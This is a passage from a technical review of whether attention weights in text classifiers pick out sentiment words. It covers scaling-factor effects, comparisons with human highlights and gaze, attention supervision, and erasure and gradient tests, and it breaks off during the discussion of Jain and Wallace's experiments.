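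The scaling factor determines which influence wins, because the formula divides the term with π by λ and the other two by λ². Suppose v · w is −0.1, ‖v‖² is 4, ρ is 2 for both kinds of label-relevant word, and π is +1 for the positive word and −1 for the negative one. Ignoring F and multiplying everything by Nλ², these invented values give the following pushes on the attention score:

| Scaling factor | Positive word | Neutral word | Negative word |
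|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +7 | 0 | +9 |
| 100 | −2 | 0 | +18 |

At 10, both label-relevant words rise above the neutral one. At 100, the positive word falls below it.

A very small scaling factor λ causes a different problem, because the update formula for the polarity scores contains the term (v · w / λ) ρ. Since ρ is positive for both "superb" and "terrible", this term pushes their polarity scores in the same direction, and when λ is small it can outweigh the terms that pull them apart.

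Sun and Lu's analysis assumes a balanced collection in which every word is clearly positive, negative or neutral, and it describes training close to a minimum of the loss. Determining whether it holds for ordinary text requires measurement.

### Sorting the vocabulary by label

To form their groups, Sun and Lu compute a signed version of label purity from a word's counts in positive training texts (f₊) and negative ones (f₋):

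γ = (f₊ − f₋) / (f₊ + f₋)

A word is positive if its label purity, γ, is above 0.5 and it occurs more than five times in positive texts. It is negative if γ is below −0.5 and it occurs more than five times in negative texts. Neutral words have a γ between −0.1 and 0.1, and their counts in positive and negative texts differ by less than five. "Best", with a γ of 0.61 in Lu and colleagues' data, would be positive. All words are used in training, but words that fit none of these definitions do not appear in the comparison.

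The neutral group probably contains many rare words and few as common as "film", because its words must have a small difference between their positive and negative counts. A word that occurs once under each label qualifies, but a word with 500 positive and 480 negative occurrences does not, because its counts differ by 20, even though its γ is only 0.02. Training changes the scores of rare words less, so frequency may explain part of any gap between neutral and label-relevant words.

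### Results at a scaling factor of 10

Sun and Lu trained their classifier on SST, IMDB and the messages about hockey and baseball. They started from random word vectors so that earlier training could not influence the result. With 100-dimensional vectors, the usual scaling factor is the square root of 100.

At this setting, the classifier behaved as the analysis predicts on all three datasets. Positive words generally had positive polarity scores, negative words had negative ones, and neutral words stayed around zero. The label-relevant words, both positive and negative, generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. The same held for a dataset with three topics (motorcycles, medicine and guns) and, on SST, for additive attention, which computes the scores with a small extra layer.

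On SST, negative words also scored higher than positive ones. A slightly negative v · w would produce the same gap, as in the first row of the table above, even though the formula does not inherently favour negative words. We therefore cannot conclude from the gap that complaints are more informative than praise.

The attention weights showed a similar but less tidy pattern. Sun and Lu averaged each word's weight over the SST test texts and found that label-relevant words tended to have larger averages than neutral ones. Some neutral outliers came from the three-word text "is this progress", mentioned earlier. A word that occurs in only a few test texts can get a high average because one of them is short.

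### Why the pattern can disappear without hurting accuracy

At a scaling factor of 100, the separation on SST broke down. Positive words now had lower attention scores than neutral words, while negative words did not. Accuracy hardly changed, as these test results (in per cent) show:

| Scaling factor | SST | SST, recurrent encoder | IMDB | Hockey or baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
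| 1 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 89.3 | 92.8 |

The SST test set has 1,821 texts, so the difference between 82.2% and 81.2% is about 18 texts and could easily be due to chance. The further drop to 79.6% is more likely to be real, but there is no similar drop in either of the other two datasets.

A large scaling factor makes all attention scores small, and the softmax turns small differences in score into nearly equal weights. On SST at a factor of 10, the scores in Sun and Lu's plot range from about −1.5 to 2, so a word at the top gets about 33 times the weight of one at the bottom. At a factor of 100, the scores range only from about −0.05 to 0.10, and the ratio shrinks to about 1.16. The classifier then nearly takes a plain average of the polarity scores, which compensate by growing to roughly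 twice their former range. A word with a polarity score of −20 and a weight of 0.05 has the same effect as one with a score of −10 and a weight of 0.10.

Sun and Lu also tested the role of v · w by adding a penalty to the loss to keep v · w small. Positive and negative words then both scored higher than neutral ones, even with a large scaling factor. This supports their account of what had gone wrong. Adjusting the training in this way can therefore make a heat map readable, but it leaves the classifier about as accurate as before.

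At the other extreme, a factor of 0.001 makes the softmax put nearly all the weight on one word, and the classifier without an encoder does little better than guessing. With a recurrent encoder, the classifier still reaches 79.8%, because a single position can contain information from the whole text.

### Shortcut words count as successes

Sun and Lu show that, given suitable settings, attention can track words' association with the label across a whole vocabulary, but they cannot show that it tracks sentiment, because their sorting rule uses the same information as the classifier. A director's name with nine positive occurrences and one negative has a γ of 0.8, so the rule classes it as a positive word. If the classifier then gives the name a high attention score, that counts as evidence that attention works, just as it would for "superb".

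The rule can also misjudge evaluative words. "Good" may appear so often in phrases like "not good" or "a good idea, badly executed" that it falls below the 0.5 threshold and drops out of the comparison, even though a reader would call it one of the clearest sentiment words in the collection. In the hockey and baseball data, the label-relevant words are mostly topical, and the pattern is the same as on film reviews, as the theory predicts.

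### Words that people rated as emotional

Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, compared attention with ratings unrelated to the classifier's labels. Their transformers had six layers of eight heads and one more attention layer on top, so they first had to calculate how much attention each input word receives in total. Their method, layer-wise attention tracing, starts with one unit of attention at the top and divides it among the positions in the text according to the weights of the last attention layer. It then passes each share down through the layers below in proportion to their self-attention weights. If the position of "film" holds 0.4 and 70% of its attention in the layer below goes to "terrible", then "terrible" receives 0.28 from "film".

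The tracing leaves out every part of the transformer except attention, including the residual connections, which carry each position's vector past the attention step unchanged. It also follows each head number separately, so attention at head 4 in one layer passes only to head 4 in the next layer down, although the model mixes the outputs of all heads between layers. The result therefore summarizes the attention weights but cannot show exactly where information came from.

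One of Wu and colleagues' models classified SST reviews on the five-point scale with 47.5% accuracy. The other used transcripts of people talking about emotional events in their lives to estimate how positive or negative the speaker felt in each five-second window. For both models, the researchers averaged each word's traced attention over the test texts. The averages were high for "sorry", "painful" and "unsatisfying" in the reviews and for "congratulations" and "comfortable" in the transcripts, but not for function words in either.

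They then compared these averages with a list of nearly 14,000 words that volunteers had rated for pleasantness on a scale from 1 to 9. Because attention has no sign, they expected a U-shaped relationship, with high attention at both ends of the scale and low attention in the middle. Both models showed this pattern, across 2,335 words for the SST reviews and 660 for the life stories, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the reported t-values imply that the U-shape accounts for only about 2% of the variation in attention between words on SST and about 6% on the life stories. A score based on gradients, which measures how sensitive the output is to a word's vector, showed no clear U-shape, even though it correlated strongly with attention on SST (0.80).

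Wu and colleagues also calculated the share of attention that each head gives to strongly emotional words in texts that contain them. All heads gave these words more attention than equal weights would have. The most specialised head, in the life-story model, gave 24% to very negative words, while the other heads averaged about 15%.

These results are better evidence than label counts that attention favours emotional words. However, they would miss the hard case of high attention on names, because the comparison covers only words on the rated list, and a list of ordinary vocabulary is unlikely to include a surname like "Spielberg".

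*Text Classification with Lexicon from PreAttention Mechanism* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different word list. It reports that words with higher attention are more likely to appear in a hand-made lexicon of 8,222 subjective words, although the overall overlap is modest because the lexicon is not specific to the datasets.

Rusnachenko and Loukachevitch (2020), in *Attention-Based Neural Networks for Sentiment Attitude Extraction using Distant Supervision*, studied classifiers that classify one party's attitude towards another in a sentence from Russian political news as positive, negative or neutral. Placeholders replace all the names, so the classifiers cannot use names as shortcuts. The researchers compared how much attention different groups of words received in sentences expressing a positive or negative attitude and in neutral ones.

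Only the classifier with a recurrent encoder showed a clear difference. After training with a large additional collection, it gave words that express an attitude between parties, such as "condemn", 20 percentage points more attention in sentences with an attitude than in neutral ones. Other words from a sentiment lexicon received 9 points more, and nouns outside the lexicon 9 points less. Without the additional collection, nouns gained the most, at 12 points, compared with 7 for the attitude words and 5 for the other sentiment words. The same architecture can therefore shift attention towards either nouns or sentiment words, depending on the training data. The shift towards attitude words is partly built in, because the additional collection was labelled automatically with the help of a lexicon of exactly these words.

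### Punctuation and parts of speech

Much of the attention in larger classifiers goes to tokens that indicate neither sentiment nor topic. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measured attention by part of speech in an ordinary recurrent classifier and found that punctuation received 28.6% on Yelp reviews and 34.0% on Amazon reviews. Although a full stop expresses no opinion, its vector can contain information that the encoder has carried there from other words. When the researchers trained the encoder to keep the vectors at different positions more distinct, punctuation's share fell to 3.1% on Yelp and 13.8% on Amazon, and adjectives received about 50% more attention across four sentiment datasets.

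Training BERT on sentiment seems to change only slightly how it divides attention between content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) and function words (such as "the"). Jang, Byun and Shin (2024), in *A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware*, recorded which other word each word in a text attended to most in the last layer, and whether that was a content word or a function word. After training on SST-2, their index for content words rose from 1.13 to 1.15, and the one for function words fell from 0.70 to 0.65. By comparison, training BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical raised the index for function words from 0.38 to 0.73. The measure could not detect a shift from topic words such as "film" to sentiment words such as "terrible", because both are content words.

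Averages of this kind can also hide differences between heads. *AttentionMix* (2023), which uses BERT's attention to create additional training examples, found two heads that worked particularly well for this on SST. One, in the first layer, gives more attention to adjectives, adverbs and verbs. The other, in one of the last layers, gives very high attention to punctuation, which suggests that a head can be useful for this task without focusing on meaningful words.

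### Topic words in pretrained models

The previous section left open how much of BERT's grouping of words by topic survives training on sentiment. Talebpour, Garcia Seco de Herrera and Jameel partly answer this in *Topics in Contextualised Attention Embeddings* (2023). They compared BERT with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They averaged each word's attention weights over all the sentences containing it and clustered words with similar attention patterns. They then counted how many of a cluster's top 20 words were also in the top 20 of a topic from the topic model.

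For BERT, the most common overlap reached 17 of 20 words on both 20 Newsgroups and IMDB. For DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, it reached 12 on 20 Newsgroups and 10 on IMDB. The figures depend on the clustering method, since a simpler method produced overlaps of 0 or 1. The shared words for a computing topic also included some odd ones, such as "organisation", "com" and "nntp", which probably come from newsgroup message headers and have little to do with computing.

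Talebpour and colleagues also trained BERT to classify the IMDB reviews and repeated the clustering. They measured the clusters' coherence, which is higher when the top words are more closely related. With 20 clusters, coherence fell in 9 of the 12 layers, but the average over all layers fell only from 0.40 to 0.38. By this measure, sentiment training preserves most of the topical grouping.

The clusters show which words have similar attention patterns, but a topic word could belong to a neat cluster and still receive little attention. Talebpour and colleagues give one example of the weights themselves, for the sentence "This movie is terrible but it has some good effects". In BERT's eleventh layer, "effects" and "terrible" have nearly equal weights (0.112 and 0.111), followed by "good" with 0.102 and "movie" with 0.072. In DistilBERT, "movie" has a slightly higher weight than "terrible".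 The example shows no sign of a preference for evaluative words over topical ones, though a single sentence is weak evidence.

A model that has to work across topics may give topical words less attention. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018) studied classifiers that decide whether a sentence is an argument about a given topic, including topics that were not in the training data. The words with the highest average attention included few topical words but many adverbs and adjectives, along with verbs such as "oppose" and "undermine". This is partly because the averages cover many topics, and a word like "violates" can recur in arguments about several of them. In an individual sentence about school uniforms, however, the model gave high attention to "students" and "wear".

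### Self-attention on sentiment and topic tasks

If attention served mainly to pick out label-relevant words, it should be about as useful for topics as for sentiment. Letarte, Paradis and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Self-Attention for Sentiment Analysis*, tested this with a small transformer that has one attention head per layer. They trained it on three topic datasets and four sentiment datasets, and compared it with a version that has an ordinary feed-forward layer in place of each self-attention layer. The larger of their two models had these error rates, in per cent:

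| Dataset | Label | Without self-attention | With self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | topic | 7.20 | 7.42 |
| DBpedia | topic | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Yahoo Answers | topic | 25.90 | 25.88 |
| Yelp, two-way | sentiment | 6.42 | 4.77 |
| Yelp, five stars | sentiment | 38.92 | 36.03 |
| Amazon, two-way | sentiment | 5.82 | 4.52 |
| Amazon, five stars | sentiment | 40.58 | 38.67 |

Self-attention lowered the error on all four sentiment datasets, by about 2 percentage points on average, but made almost no difference on the topic datasets. In the smaller model, it improved sentiment classification by an average of only 1.1 points and again did not help topic classification.

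In topic classification, words throughout the text attended to the same few key terms, such as "microsoft" and "settlement" in a business story. A classifier without attention can find these terms just as well, since each one indicates the topic on its own. In sentiment classification, words mostly attended to their neighbours. On the sentiment datasets other than two-way Yelp, about 63% of the attention in the smaller model stayed within three words of the attending word, compared with 16% on the topic datasets. In one five-star review, the highlighted pairs included "never" with "disappointed", two negative words that together express praise.

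Two-way Yelp was an exception, but it fits this explanation. The smaller model's attention did not concentrate on neighbouring words, and its error fell by only 0.13 points. The five-star version of the same reviews produced the usual pattern, and Letarte and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Self-attention therefore helps with sentiment largely by combining words into phrases. In such a model, a high weight from "never" to "disappointed" means that the two words belong together. A reader of a heat map would probably misread it as a sign that "disappointed" pushed the prediction towards the negative label.

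### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Applied work still presents attention as a way to pick out sentiment words. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026), for example, adds an attention layer to a recurrent classifier for this stated purpose. Measurements on current language models show that attention is only moderately higher on emotional words than on others.

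Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, examined versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models name a text's emotion when prompted and were not trained as classifiers. To find the attention heads that matter for emotion, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one cue, such as a "delicious" or a "rotten" cake. They selected heads whose output shifts the predicted emotion when copied from one sentence to the other, then kept those that concentrate on content words in ordinary dialogues. This left 4 to 20 heads per model.

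For each of these heads, Tang and colleagues took the 30% of content words that received the most attention in a passage of dialogue. They then divided the share of emotion words in this group by the share in the whole passage. The ratio was 1.58 for Gemma, 1.37 for Qwen and 1.38 for Llama. If 20% of the content words in a passage are emotion words, a ratio of 1.5 means that emotion words make up 30% of the most-attended ones. Heads chosen at random had ratios between 1.06 and 1.37, so a weak bias toward emotion words seems to be common throughout these models.

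The ratios cover only content words, so they leave out much of the attention. Even in the selected heads, about 25% of the attention in Gemma, 40% in Qwen and 60% in Llama goes to sink tokens, which attract attention regardless of what the text is about. The measure also cannot separate topical words from evaluative ones, because the emotion words come from a lexicon of associations, where a word such as "funeral" can count as emotional even when it expresses no judgment.

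Heads can also specialise in what they add to a model's output. *Head Pursuit* (2025) scores heads by how well their outputs match the directions of particular words, and finds some that reliably promote sentiment words when a model generates text. Such a head need not attend to sentiment words, since it could use information that earlier layers stored at the position of a neutral token.

It is hard to measure how reliably attention finds an informative word in real reviews, because nobody knows for certain which word is informative. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression*, avoided this problem by using simulated data. Each example contained 100 random vectors. One of them determined the outcome, and its position varied between examples. After training on 9,000 examples, standard attention with one head found the right vector in 69% of new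 cases, though it could name more than one candidate. A modified version that scores each vector only against itself reached 79%.

The difference in prediction error was much larger, with 14.9 for standard attention and 7.3 for the modified version. A regression method that assumes the right vector is in the same position in every example located it only 10% of the time, yet its error of 15.2 was barely worse than standard attention's. A model can thus attend to the right item in most cases and still gain little accuracy from doing so.

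## Comparisons with readers: attention against the words people mark

A word list rates "good" the same way in every review, but readers can judge whether a classifier attends to the right words in a particular one. Researchers have asked people to highlight the words that reveal a review's sentiment, and have recorded where people look as they read. Agreement with readers would show that attention heat maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful to how the classifier reaches its decision.

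### Highlights for 5,000 restaurant reviews

Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, collected highlights for 5,000 Yelp restaurant reviews. Three people annotated each review, and the resulting 15,000 sets of highlights are public as Yelp-HAT. The annotators first read the whole review and decided whether it was positive, negative or neither. They then went back and highlighted the words that indicated this sentiment. In a pilot with eight people, reading first led to slightly higher agreement than highlighting while reading (73% versus 69%).

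Sen and colleagues compared the highlights with three classifiers. Two have a recurrent encoder and an attention layer. One encoder reads only from left to right, while the other reads in both directions, so its vector for each word can contain information from both sides. The third, a rationale model, selects some words and bases its prediction on those alone. Sen and colleagues tuned it to select about as many words as people do, which put it at a disadvantage because it is more accurate when it selects more.

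They measured overlap by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word has a higher attention weight than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means no relation, and 1 means that every highlighted word outranks all the others. The ranges cover the three sets of highlights:

| Compared with individual readers | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
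|---|---|---|---|
| Another reader | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Two-directional classifier | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| One-directional classifier | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |
| Rationale model | 0.62–0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51–0.52 |

On short reviews, the bidirectional classifier's attention matched readers' highlights almost as closely as the readers' highlights matched each other. Its score rose to 0.79 for words that all three readers had highlighted.

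Disagreement among readers limits how high these scores can go. In the 50-word reviews, each of the three readers highlighted 10 to 12 words on average, but only 5 words were highlighted by all three, and 22 by at least one. Some readers marked single words and others whole sentences, and they disagreed on whether "I come here often" is praise. Attention can still score higher than readers do against each other, because it ranks every word, while a word is either highlighted or not, which leaves many pairs tied.

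Agreement also fell as reviews got longer, which Sen and colleagues attribute partly to conflicting opinions in long reviews. Something else must also contribute, because as length rose from 50 to 200 words, agreement between readers fell by about 0.04, while the bidirectional classifier's agreement with readers fell by about 0.08.

A classifier can be accurate even when its attention doesn't match the words readers mark. On the 50-word reviews, the one-directional classifier was right 91% of the time and the two-directional one 93%, despite the large gap in overlap. On the 200-word reviews, both were right 88% of the time.

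A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when its overlap score is perfect. In the earlier example, "The Spielberg film was terrible", a reader would probably highlight only "terrible". That word also has the largest attention weight, so the AUC is 1, although the director's name cancels almost half of the word's effect. If the name had the largest weight instead, the AUC would drop to 0.75, but the heat map would be no less faithful.

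### Word classes and opposite sentiment

Sen and colleagues also compared the kinds of word that readers and classifiers select. If a reader highlighted 12 words, they took the 12 words with the most attention and computed the share of nouns, adjectives and so on in both sets. They then correlated the two lists of shares. Random selection already gives a correlation of about 0.85 on the 50-word reviews, so they rescaled the results to make 0 the level of random selection and 1 a perfect match:

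| Similarity of word classes | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-directional classifier | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| One-directional classifier | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Rationale model | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

In the 50-word reviews, singular nouns made up 38% of the words that all readers highlighted and 37% of those the two-directional classifier selected. Adjectives made up 24% and 23%. Sen and colleagues report that nouns make up only 9.5% of all words in the reviews and adjectives only 2%, and conclude that readers and classifier heavily favour both. But their shares for all word classes in the reviews add up to 32% instead of 100%. Rescaled to 100%, nouns make up about 30% of the text and adjectives about 6%. On that basis, readers and classifier select adjectives nearly four times as often as their share of the text would suggest, but nouns only about 1.3 times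 as often.

Nouns are still the largest group, and in restaurant reviews many of them are topical. Annotators may have good reason to mark them. One review on the page for WPI's *YELP-HAT Dataset* begins "Food is good, but service terrible", and someone who marks the complaint as a phrase will mark "service" along with "terrible". A classifier can therefore match readers closely without separating topical words from evaluative ones. Names are harder to assess because the counts contain no singular proper nouns, even for the reviews as a whole. The names of restaurants and people were probably counted in other classes.

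The third measure uses a dictionary of positive and negative words to calculate the ratio of selected words that contradict the label to those that match it. In negative reviews of 50 words, the ratio was 0.20 for readers, 0.19 for the two-directional classifier, 0.44 for the rationale model and 2.28 for the one-directional classifier. Readers therefore highlighted one positive word for every five negative ones, but Sen and colleagues describe this as more positive words than negative ones, which contradicts their own definition. In positive reviews, readers and all three models selected few negative words, with ratios from 0.04 to 0.08.

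The one-directional classifier put most of its attention on words like "good" in reviews that it usually classified correctly as negative. One possible reason is that the vector at "good" also contains information about a preceding "not", although the heat map would highlight only "good".

### Where people look

Highlighting requires a deliberate decision about each word, whereas eye-tracking records how often and how long readers look at it. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) used two eye-tracking datasets. ZuCo contains recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from SST film reviews. For ETSA-II, seven people read 392 sentences from Amazon film reviews and Twitter and labelled each as positive or negative. The paper's classifier had no encoder, so each attention weight belonged to a single word.

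Zhao and colleagues compared the four words with the most attention in each sentence with the four that readers looked at most. The overlap was about 50% on ZuCo and 40% on ETSA-II, both higher than with random weights. In an 18-word sentence, two random sets of four words would share 22% of their words on average.

They also divided the share of each word class among the top four words by its share in the whole sentence. A value above 1 means that the class receives extra attention. The ranges for readers cover four measures, such as the number of looks and the total reading time:

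| Word class | ZuCo, classifier | ZuCo, readers | ETSA-II, classifier | ETSA-II, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 1.66 | 1.73–1.94 | 2.51 | 1.50–1.68 |
| Nouns | 1.59 | 1.45–1.53 | 1.23 | 1.27–1.35 |
| Adverbs | 1.05 | 1.41–1.49 | 1.90 | 1.26–1.35 |
| Verbs | 1.43 | 1.15–1.25 | 1.13 | 1.26–1.30 |

On ETSA-II, the classifier favoured adjectives and adverbs much more than readers did. On ZuCo, it favoured nouns almost as much as adjectives, while readers distinguished more clearly between the two. The ZuCo classifier also had a neutral class and was less accurate, which may explain part of the difference.

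Zhao and colleagues also tested attention against words from a sentiment dictionary. If a sentence contained three such words, they checked how many of them were among its three most attended words. The classifier did better than random weights on both collections. On ETSA-II, it picked out negative words in negative sentences and positive words in positive sentences better than readers' gaze did. On ZuCo, it did about as well as readers overall, but readers did better on neutral and positive sentences.

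Gaze is a doubtful guide to which words carry sentiment, however, because people also look longer at rare words. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) found that a simple measure of word rarity predicted gaze on the ZuCo film reviews better than any of the transformers tested. The readers also had to rate the film after only 47 of the 400 sentences, so they were not classifying most of what they read.

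Brandl and colleagues found little or no correlation between gaze and the average attention in BERT's last layer. The correlation was much higher, around 0.6, for attention flow, which treats the weights in all layers as pipes of different widths and calculates how much can flow from each input word to the top. Training BERT on sentiment did not significantly change the correlation, so the match with gaze must come mostly from BERT's earlier training on general text. We can infer little from it about whether BERT attends to the words that matter for sentiment. On nouns, the correlation was only 0.16.

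### Training attention to follow readers

Training can bring a classifier's attention closer to the words readers mark. Attention supervision does this by adding a term to the loss that grows as the attention weights diverge from those marks.

In *Sequence classification with human attention*, Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018) alternated between training a classifier to predict the labels of sentences and training its attention to match how long people's eyes rested on each word in sentences from eye-tracking collections. The two sets of sentences did not have to overlap, so nobody needed to record people reading the sentiment data.

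Barrett and colleagues tested the classifier on positive and negative sentiment in tweets and text messages. The average F1 score over these four tests, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 50.0 to 52.4. The largest gain was on negative tweets, from 35.7 to 40.2. But when they replaced the gaze data with a measure of word rarity, the average still rose to 51.3. More than half of the gain can therefore come from attending less to common words, without any gaze data.

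Choi, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Less is More*, used a sentiment dictionary in place of marks on each text. A dictionary cannot settle which sentiment words matter in a given sentence. In "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick", both "crowded" and "quick" express an opinion, but only "crowded" supports a negative label. Choi and colleagues therefore first trained the classifier to attend to all dictionary words and then tested each one in each training text. They set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the other weights and computed the prediction again. If the probability changed by less than 0.3, they lowered the word's target for attention in that text. They then retrained the classifier and repeated the procedure. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

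| Attention training | SST | IMDB | Hockey or baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.96 | 88.07 | 86.04 |
| Word list | 85.12 | 89.30 | 87.19 |
| Word list, then tests on each text | 85.72 | 90.10 | 89.13 |

BERT was still more accurate on all three, with 91.67%, 94.10% and 93.25%. For hockey and baseball, the word list was made up of automatically detected names. Using such a list on film reviews would encourage shortcuts.

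Choi and colleagues also asked people to mark the relevant words in 500 IMDB reviews. With 500 training reviews, the human marks led to higher accuracy than the dictionary alone. The dictionary combined with tests on each text became more accurate than the human marks once there were 1,000 or more training reviews, because it needed no further human work.

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), human judges preferred explanations from a classifier whose attention was supervised with words people had marked over those from one with ordinary attention. Ordinary attention still did better than random selection.

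Supervising attention can make a heat map more convincing without changing which words the classifier uses, because polarity scores can grow to offset lower weights, as they did in Sun and Lu's experiments. In an extreme case, supervision might lower the weight of "Spielberg" from 0.30 to 0.03 while its polarity score grew from 3 to 30, leaving the name's contribution at 0.9.

Attention in transformers can also change without much effect on accuracy. McGuire and Tomuro (2021) used eye-tracking and brain-imaging data to bring BERT's attention closer to human reading on a task that identifies relations in sentences. Overall performance hardly changed, although the supervised models made different errors. In sentiment classification, gaze data can even raise attention on topical words. When Zhao and colleagues added gaze prediction as a second training task, attention in one example sentence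 increased on both "best" and "television". The F1 score rose from 65.9 to as much as 68.7 on ZuCo and from 79.1 to 80.4 on ETSA-II, but the gaze data came from the same collections used for testing, so the gain may not carry over to new sentences.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, trained the attention of a bidirectional recurrent classifier on the Yelp-HAT highlights. This brought its attention closer to readers' choices without lowering its performance. On these reviews, a rougher target worked even better. It kept mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives and weighted each word by how often annotators had highlighted it across the collection. Much of the agreement with readers therefore seems to depend on which words people usually mark, regardless of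 a word's role in a particular review.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested models with as many as five recurrent layers under the attention layer. Deeper models performed better, but their attention agreed less with the words readers marked, under every training method tested. After preliminary tests on models like BERT, the researchers thought they were unlikely to find a single layer or head whose attention looked plausible.

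Other recent work uses different records of human attention. In *Aligning Human and Machine Attention for Enhanced Supervised Learning*, Chriqui, Yahav and colleagues (2025) propose training models on what people report having paid attention to. They write that earlier attempts to align human and machine attention had only limited success. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) compares model attention with the eye movements of people reading language models' answers. It notes that earlier studies disagree on whether training a model on the readers' task makes its attention more like theirs. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) tests whether attention predicts how often readers' eyes jump back to earlier words. When comparing two models' attention, it excludes attention on the start of the sentence, which could otherwise dominate the result.

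For sentiment, the closest comparison between readers and recent language models uses the words the models name when asked, not their attention weights. In the revised version of *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral classify SST reviews and then list the words that supported the label. The models classified the English reviews almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.98, but the words they listed agreed only moderately with those people marked, mostly scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The words that people and models chose most often included nouns, adjectives and adverbs in about equal numbers.

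Brandl and Eberle also ran an erasure test, masking the chosen words one at a time, starting with the most influential. Masking the words that the models had listed lowered the models' confidence at least as quickly as masking the words that people had marked. Gradient attribution often gave its highest scores to structural tokens, such as the marker for the start of the text, which no reader would mark.

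## Interventions: whether changing attention changes the prediction

Comparing attention weights with readers' choices cannot show which words a classifier used. To find out, researchers change the attention weights or the text and record what happens to the prediction. Different changes can give quite different answers, even for "The Spielberg film was terrible", which the classifier in the worked example labels negative:

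| Change | Weight of "Spielberg" | Weight of "terrible" | Total | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.49 | −1.07 | 0.26 |
| Give all words equal weight | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Delete "terrible" | 0.58 | – | +1.75 | 0.85 |
| Delete "Spielberg" | – | 0.70 | −2.79 | 0.06 |

Replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones tests whether the prediction depends on how the classifier distributes its attention. Here the verdict stays negative because "terrible" has a stronger polarity score than "Spielberg". An erasure test deletes a word to measure whether the prediction depends on it. Deleting "terrible" flips the verdict, while deleting "Spielberg" makes it more strongly negative. The two words with the most attention therefore both strongly affect the prediction, in opposite directions, although the verdict would be negative even without learned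 attention.

Deleting the director's name also raises the weight of "terrible" from 0.49 to 0.70. If we set the name's weight to zero and left the others unchanged, the probability would fall to 0.12 instead of 0.06.

In this classifier, deleting a word has the same effect as setting its weight to zero and rescaling the rest. With a recurrent encoder, the two differ because the vectors at other positions may still contain information about the zero-weighted word.

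### Attention compared with gradients and erasure

The dispute over attention as an explanation began in earnest with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing them should change the predictions. They tested both on classifiers with a bidirectional recurrent encoder.

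For the first test, they ranked the words of each text in three ways: by attention weight, by how much the output changed when they left the word out, and by the gradient. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.34 means that the rankings agree on about two thirds of the pairs. The average correlations with attention were:

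| Compared with attention | SST, negative | SST, positive | IMDB, negative | IMDB, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving words out, recurrent encoder | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Gradient, recurrent encoder | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Gradient, no recurrent encoder | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

With a recurrent encoder, the importance scores from gradients and from leaving words out agreed more with each other than either did with attention. Agreement between attention and gradients was 0.07 and 0.21 for the two classes of hockey and baseball messages, even lower than on the film reviews.

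The figures are higher without a recurrent encoder partly because of how the measure is computed. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradient. In the simple classifier of the worked example, this makes their measure proportional to the absolute value of attention weight times polarity, so it depends directly on the attention weight.

It is also hard to say how high the correlation should be. A review of 179 words, the average length in their IMDB data, has 15,931 pairs of words, and in most pairs neither word matters much. Two rankings could therefore agree on the ten most important words and still have a low τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that any threshold would be subjective and that neither of the other measures is a gold standard. A high τ is also possible when attention is seriously misleading. In the Spielberg sentence, ranking the words by attention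 gives the same order as ranking them by how much the prediction changes when each is left out, so τ is 1, but the attention weights don't show that the name works against the verdict.

### Different weights, same prediction

For the second test, Jain and Wallace left the encoder's vectors unchanged and shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. For many texts, the typical change in the output was small, even when one word had originally received most of the attention.

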